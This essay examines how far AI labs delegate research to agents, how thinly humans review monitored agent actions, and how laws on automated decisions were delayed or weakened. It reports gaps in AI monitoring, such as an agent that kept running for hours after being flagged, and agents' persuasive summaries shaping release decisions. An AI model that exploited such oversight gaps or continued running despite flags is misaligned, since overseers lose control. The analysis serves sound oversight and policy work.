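Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, for a total of more than 21,000 blocked actions that month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes the most serious cases to people.

Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's figures to estimate how much of this work people see. The second system flags one or two records in every thousand, so its roughly 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million records a week. People read 50 of those records, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI, the researchers estimate that people see between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

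These shares cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also check code as part of their normal work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 this checking had become the main constraint on Anthropic's output. Reviewing a tiny share might also be enough if the monitors rarely missed anything serious. Outsiders can't tell whether people would catch what the monitors miss, because neither company has published a test of its human reviewers.

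Reviewers also have to act quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people still read only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but the new reviewers would need to know what to look for.

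### What people still decide

People at both companies still set research priorities and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least delegated part of the work, but in their summary they infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and release decisions. The figure doesn't support that, because a person still supervises and approves work that Claude "leads".

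There is better evidence that agents are taking over smaller research choices. In the Anthropic project where agents designed every experiment, people's only meaningful remaining role was to set the overall direction. A company-wide average could hide other projects like it. If AI leads 26% of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, people would have much less chance to notice a mistake before it affected the next experiment.

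The people who approve a release may also have less control over it than they appear to. Agents already summarise and analyse safety test results, so an executive may approve a model after reading an agent's account of the evidence. Such an account can be persuasive, as it was for the analysts in Anthropic's farmers' cooperative experiment.

Anthropic also reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person, which gives managers a reason to remove approvals. According to The Decoder, the company expects people to keep control of direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. This would leave those 100 people with a great deal to approve.

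### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

By September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's capabilities and safety.

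METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a higher estimate in November after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that estimate was also very uncertain.

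If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is just short of a doubling, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic told investors in November that it might cross it soon.

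METR's estimate relies on benchmarks of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress in research as a whole. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

Staff estimates are even less reliable. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. It is also unclear how much productivity would have to rise to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers would need to work about five times as fast, while Anthropic had estimated a need for roughly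 ten times the improvement it was then seeing.

Other evidence suggests that agents still need people for much of the work. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. The writer Ramez Naam argued that month that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

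AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test of judgement. Researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day, often after trying them on poor data. They also left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The reviewers knew they were judging AI's work, and two cases are too few to give a success rate, but the agents failed at the skills needed to set research direction.

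These findings are compatible with METR's, because an assistant can speed up research without choosing its direction. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. A doubled pace is therefore weak evidence that people have given up decisions, although it may leave them less time for each one.

### A reporting standard

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report on delegation in a common format, and propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, write the first version. Companies could then report the figures confidentially to officials or publish them in safety reports.

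| What a company would report | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss | Whether review works | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |
| Time from an agent's action to a person's fix | Whether people can respond in time | A good average may hide a few slow, serious cases |
| Automation level for each kind of task, and research in which AI leads every task | Who directs the work | The company may rate its own work |
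| Computing power that agents can spend without approval | What agents could do with their freedom | Total computing power doesn't show how risky an experiment is |
| Decisions reserved for people, and any that an agent made anyway | Whether the company keeps to its limits | A short or vague list produces few breaches |
| Share of planted bad proposals that people reject | Whether approval involves judgement | Staff may take more care if they suspect a test |

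The list of decisions reserved for humans may be the most useful item, because outsiders could object to what it left out. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list could cover expensive training runs, internal use of a new model, public release and any weakening of agent oversight. A company that listed only public release could let an agent approve the other three without reporting a breach.

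A reporting standard alone would not limit delegation. IFP, a US think tank, proposes adding thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications of AI. The thresholds would have to take effect quickly, because Claude's share of the research grew so much in six months.

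### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators often test a model shortly before its public release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees throughout development, partly because many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo is preparing to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal.

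Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams and says they will verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has pledged to match the commitment.

METR's work at Anthropic began before this commitment and is separate from it, but it illustrates what outsiders can achieve. In May METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. However, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's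 early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's findings before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it does not rule out giving them to a regulator in confidence.

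METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. An embedded evaluator would be more independent if the company could not end the arrangement because of an unwelcome finding. The evaluator would also need the right to report serious problems to the government without the company's approval.

### Promises that companies can change

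Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to The Next Web, the company has since argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and has called for a way to verify a pause across several companies and countries.

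The reasoning behind this withdrawal could also apply to decisions reserved for humans. If human approval delayed each training run by a week and a rival did not require it, the company would have the same reason to drop the requirement. Still, one withdrawal does not show that every voluntary limit will fail.

The commitments to embed evaluators and Anthropic's plans to keep publishing its measurements are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable.

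Some duties have legal force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. But a company can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so it can generally withdraw a promise before breaking it. Investors may also be able to sue over false statements in a share offering, but Anthropic's statement that it is considering human approval commits it to very little.

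Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific disclosures about delegation. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that the state require companies to report automation levels. If legislators adopted that recommendation, companies would have to keep reporting even when the numbers became embarrassing. To keep particular decisions with people, legislators would also have to name those decisions in the law.

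## Whether rules have come in time and lasted

France limited automated decisions in a data protection law of January 1978, when few organisations owned a computer that could make one. The law resulted from an outcry in 1974, when the newspaper Le Monde revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files on every citizen through a single identity number. The law barred courts from basing any judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

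The EU put a similar rule into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive and gave member states until October 1998 to write it into national law. Several were late, and France did not finish updating its law until 2004. In 2016 the EU replaced Article 15 with Article 22 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018.

### Four decades with few cases

Hardly anyone used the rule at first. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017), noted that the 1995 version had seldom come before a court. The EU's top court first interpreted Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, almost 46 years after the French law.

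The word "solely" explains part of this. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court held that SCHUFA's credit scores fell outside the rule because lenders made the decisions, an argument the EU court rejected nine years later. People also had to know about a decision before they could object. Under British law before 2018, someone who wanted to prevent an automated decision generally had to write to the organisation first. Organisations that broke the rule also risked little. The French data protection authority could not impose fines until 2004, and even then it could fine no more than €150,000 for a first breach. Uber's fine in 2026 was about 5,500 times as large.

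There may also have been few fully automated decisions to challenge. That can't be the whole explanation, because many lenders were already using credit scores by the 1990s.

The rule was in place when people eventually needed it, but enforcement was slow. From 2009 French school-leavers applied to university through a national website called Admission Post-Bac. On oversubscribed courses that could not select by merit, an algorithm alone determined who got an offer, in some cases by lottery. In 2017 the data protection authority, citing the 1978 law, told the ministry to stop. The following year the ministry replaced the website with Parcoursup, which has university committees rank applicants, though the committees may use software to help. Enforcement was also slow in the Uber case, where six years passed between the drivers' first complaint and the fine.

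In both cases the authorities could act without waiting for a new statute, and a principle from the mainframe era applied to a smartphone app. But the early rule did not settle how much a person must do for a decision to count as human.

### Europe postpones its duties

More recent rules have often changed before they took effect.

| Rule | Passed | First start date | Start date as of December 2026 | Difference |
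|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | April 2016 | May 2018 | May 2018 | None |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | February 2026 | January 2027, in a different form | 11 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | June 2024 | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | June 2024 | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
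| California's workplace bill | September 2025; vetoed in October | January 2026 | July 2027, under a narrower law | 18 months |

The push to delay the AI Act came largely from business. In July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter in which the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop". They complained of unclear and overlapping rules and said the relevant standards were not ready. The signatories included the heads of the insurer Axa, the bank BNP Paribas and Personio, which sells human-resources software, so some of them stood to gain directly from a delay. According to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, the Commission was not yet willing to offer a general postponement, but it proposed one that November.

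The official reasons for the delay in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly support the companies. Technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late, which made the burden heavier than expected. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), said that the AI Act defines the outcomes companies must achieve, while the standards are supposed to list clearly how to achieve them. Without the standards, an employer could know that it needed effective human oversight but not what an inspector would accept. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already spent money on compliance.

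The Commission had proposed tying the rules' new start date to the availability of standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension. But the original dates were fixed too, and another law can move the new ones just as easily.

Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only given itself more time. If the demands are excessive, as she thinks, the delay postpones the problem for companies until December 2027, but if they are justified, it leaves borrowers and workers without the protection for another 16 months.

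According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the start date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Postponing the start date therefore exempts more systems. An employer that installs worker-scoring software in mid-2027 could keep using it for years without the high-risk duties, and would have a reason not to improve its design. Systems meant for public authorities are exempt only temporarily.

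The same regulation also relaxed a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Companies that deploy high-risk AI systems will still have to train the people who oversee them once the postponed rules begin.

### Colorado and California start again

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first AI law in May 2024 but said he had reservations and wanted legislators to revise it. In August 2025, after talks on a rewrite failed, legislators postponed its start to June 2026. They replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, eight days after its introduction.

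Businesses had objected to the first law's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* (2026). The replacement drops both, along with duties to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to report discrimination to the attorney general, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told reporters that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

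Whether Colorado retreated depends on the kind of error. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its results. Someone harmed by a single wrong record, like Dana, can still ask for a correction and a human review. But a single applicant can't see discrimination that appears only across many cases. The impact assessments were meant to find that kind of discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

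Companies have objected to the replacement as well. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the draft rules were infeasible and that the state had not estimated their cost. He asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The complaint about timing is fair whatever one thinks of the rules, because a business can hardly train reviewers in December to meet a definition published in November.

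Enforcement may start later still. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the first law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. A court order agreed to by the parties, which also covers the replacement law, bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The state adopted its rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), and xAI has 28 days from then to make the request. If the court ruled in April, the attorney general could not act on a wrongful dismissal that happened in January, even after the ruling. Workers could still sue under discrimination law.

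California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. Business groups had opposed it as too broad and costly. Newsom objected that it would require any employer using even harmless software to give notice, without dealing directly with misuse. SB 947, which he signed a year later, concentrates on discipline and dismissal. It covers fewer tools but requires someone to check the evidence before a worker loses a job, so it looks more like the revision that supporters of waiting hope for. Workers who might have had some protection from January 2026 will have to wait until July 2027.

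Legislators changed both Colorado's first law and the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied. The claim that they were unworkable was therefore a prediction. It was well founded where a company could not find out what compliance meant, but much less so where compliance was only expensive. A trial with a few volunteer employers could have produced some evidence during each law's two-year waiting period.

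### Whether Washington will override the states

Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, could undo the American rules. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that broadly pre-empts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

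President Trump has since tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court has settled the dispute.

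Political pressure can stop a state bill without pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from AI developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate.

In June two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers of the largest models in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers, which include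 most laws about hiring, dismissal and insurance refusals.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a law that protects strong state rules may be as hard to pass as one that abolishes them.

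Industry's best argument for a single standard is that fifty definitions of the same product would burden small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made it at a 1 December debate described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His group also estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget by 2035, but almost all of that is tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, answered that states can test different approaches, and objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

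### Which clock to watch

Fiefia's remark is true of what AI can do. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a version of Claude that METR tested in March 2026, or about eight doublings in three years. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the recent pace at one doubling roughly every four months.

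Colorado's replacement law starts about 32 months after the governor signed the first one. If METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double eight times in that period, a 256-fold increase. The exact multiple means little, because METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the estimates come mainly from software work rather than judging insurance claims.

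Companies have moved far more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

| What is changing | Recent pace | Change over 32 months at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubles about every four months | About 256 times |
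| Share of US firms that report using AI | Up half a percentage point a month | From 18% to 34% |
| Share of decisions that a machine's output settles | No comparable national figures | Unknown |

The third row matters most for the decision boundary, and it can't be reliably inferred from the other two. Legislators could conclude from the first row alone that they are far too late, or from the second alone that they have years left. For example, if one insurer handles half of a country's claims and delegates all its refusals, while 99 smaller insurers delegate none, then only 1% of insurers have delegated refusals, but half of all refusals are delegated, assuming refusal rates are similar. A firm can also report using AI without having delegated any decision.

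People can also delegate decisions without advanced AI. Robodebt needed only arithmetic, and UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in 2019. A law that starts in 2027 comes years after people began to depend on such tools. But it may come before people depend on AI agents, since an agent may be able to handle a whole claim long before most insurers let it.

Each measure therefore sets a deadline for a different kind of rule. Capability matters most for decisions that nobody has delegated yet, because once a machine can make them cheaply, someone will want to delegate them. Adoption sets the deadline for contract terms and approval procedures, which work best if they are in place before a deployer signs. Actual delegation determines how long a deployer still has people who can take the work back, so a duty to keep a human fallback has to start before those people leave. A regulator could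 estimate this last deadline by asking large deployers each year how many decisions of each kind they make, how often a person changes the machine's answer, and how many staff could do the work without it.

### Two limits that came early

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before anyone depended on it. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons, agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had been developing such weapons, but no army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s, the Red Cross had brought in eye specialists and military experts, and Human Rights Watch had publicised American laser programmes. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban weeks before the final talks.

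The ban was acceptable to armies because it took little from them. They could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident, and they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. It also helped that people could easily imagine the injury and that inflicting it was hard to justify.

A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research to the British government in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, whichever comes first. Opponents of embryo research wanted a complete ban, while scientists wanted freedom to do research. The limit let research proceed under licence, with inspections and criminal penalties.

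The limit also did not restrict scientists' work for a quarter of a century, because nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change it grew soon afterwards. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers dropped its absolute ban on going past the limit, and in 2024 the British regulator backed extending it to 28 days. Researchers have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the law.

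Both limits had a narrow target, required little immediate sacrifice and drew a line that outsiders could recognise. Few organisations could cross either line, and embryo laboratories needed a licence. Insurers' decisions to refuse care meet almost none of these conditions. Thousands of deployers make such decisions, automation saves them money now, and a real review may look the same on paper as a two-minute approval. People do feel moral discomfort with machine decisions, but they also want quick answers.

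Some decisions come closer to meeting the conditions for a timely and lasting rule. The few states with nuclear weapons would give up little by keeping the launch decision with people, although it would be hard to verify that they had. Judges still write their own rulings in most courts, so a country that reserves this work for judges now has few suppliers to compensate and no staff to rehire. Only a handful of companies release frontier AI models, but they would resist any approval requirement that slowed them down more than their rivals.

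Lawmakers can still act quickly on AI when similar conditions hold. The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The harm was obvious, the target was narrow, and few respectable businesses would lose from the ban.

A limit that passes easily may not last once it starts to restrict what people can do. The 14-day rule went largely unchallenged until scientists could grow embryos to day 13. Within two years of the ruling that extended Article 22 to credit scores, Britain relaxed its version of the article and the Commission proposed loosening the EU's. Other causes contributed to those changes, including a general wish to cut regulation. But a country that reserves parole decisions for people today, while no machine makes them, should expect the serious argument over that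 rule to begin when a machine can.
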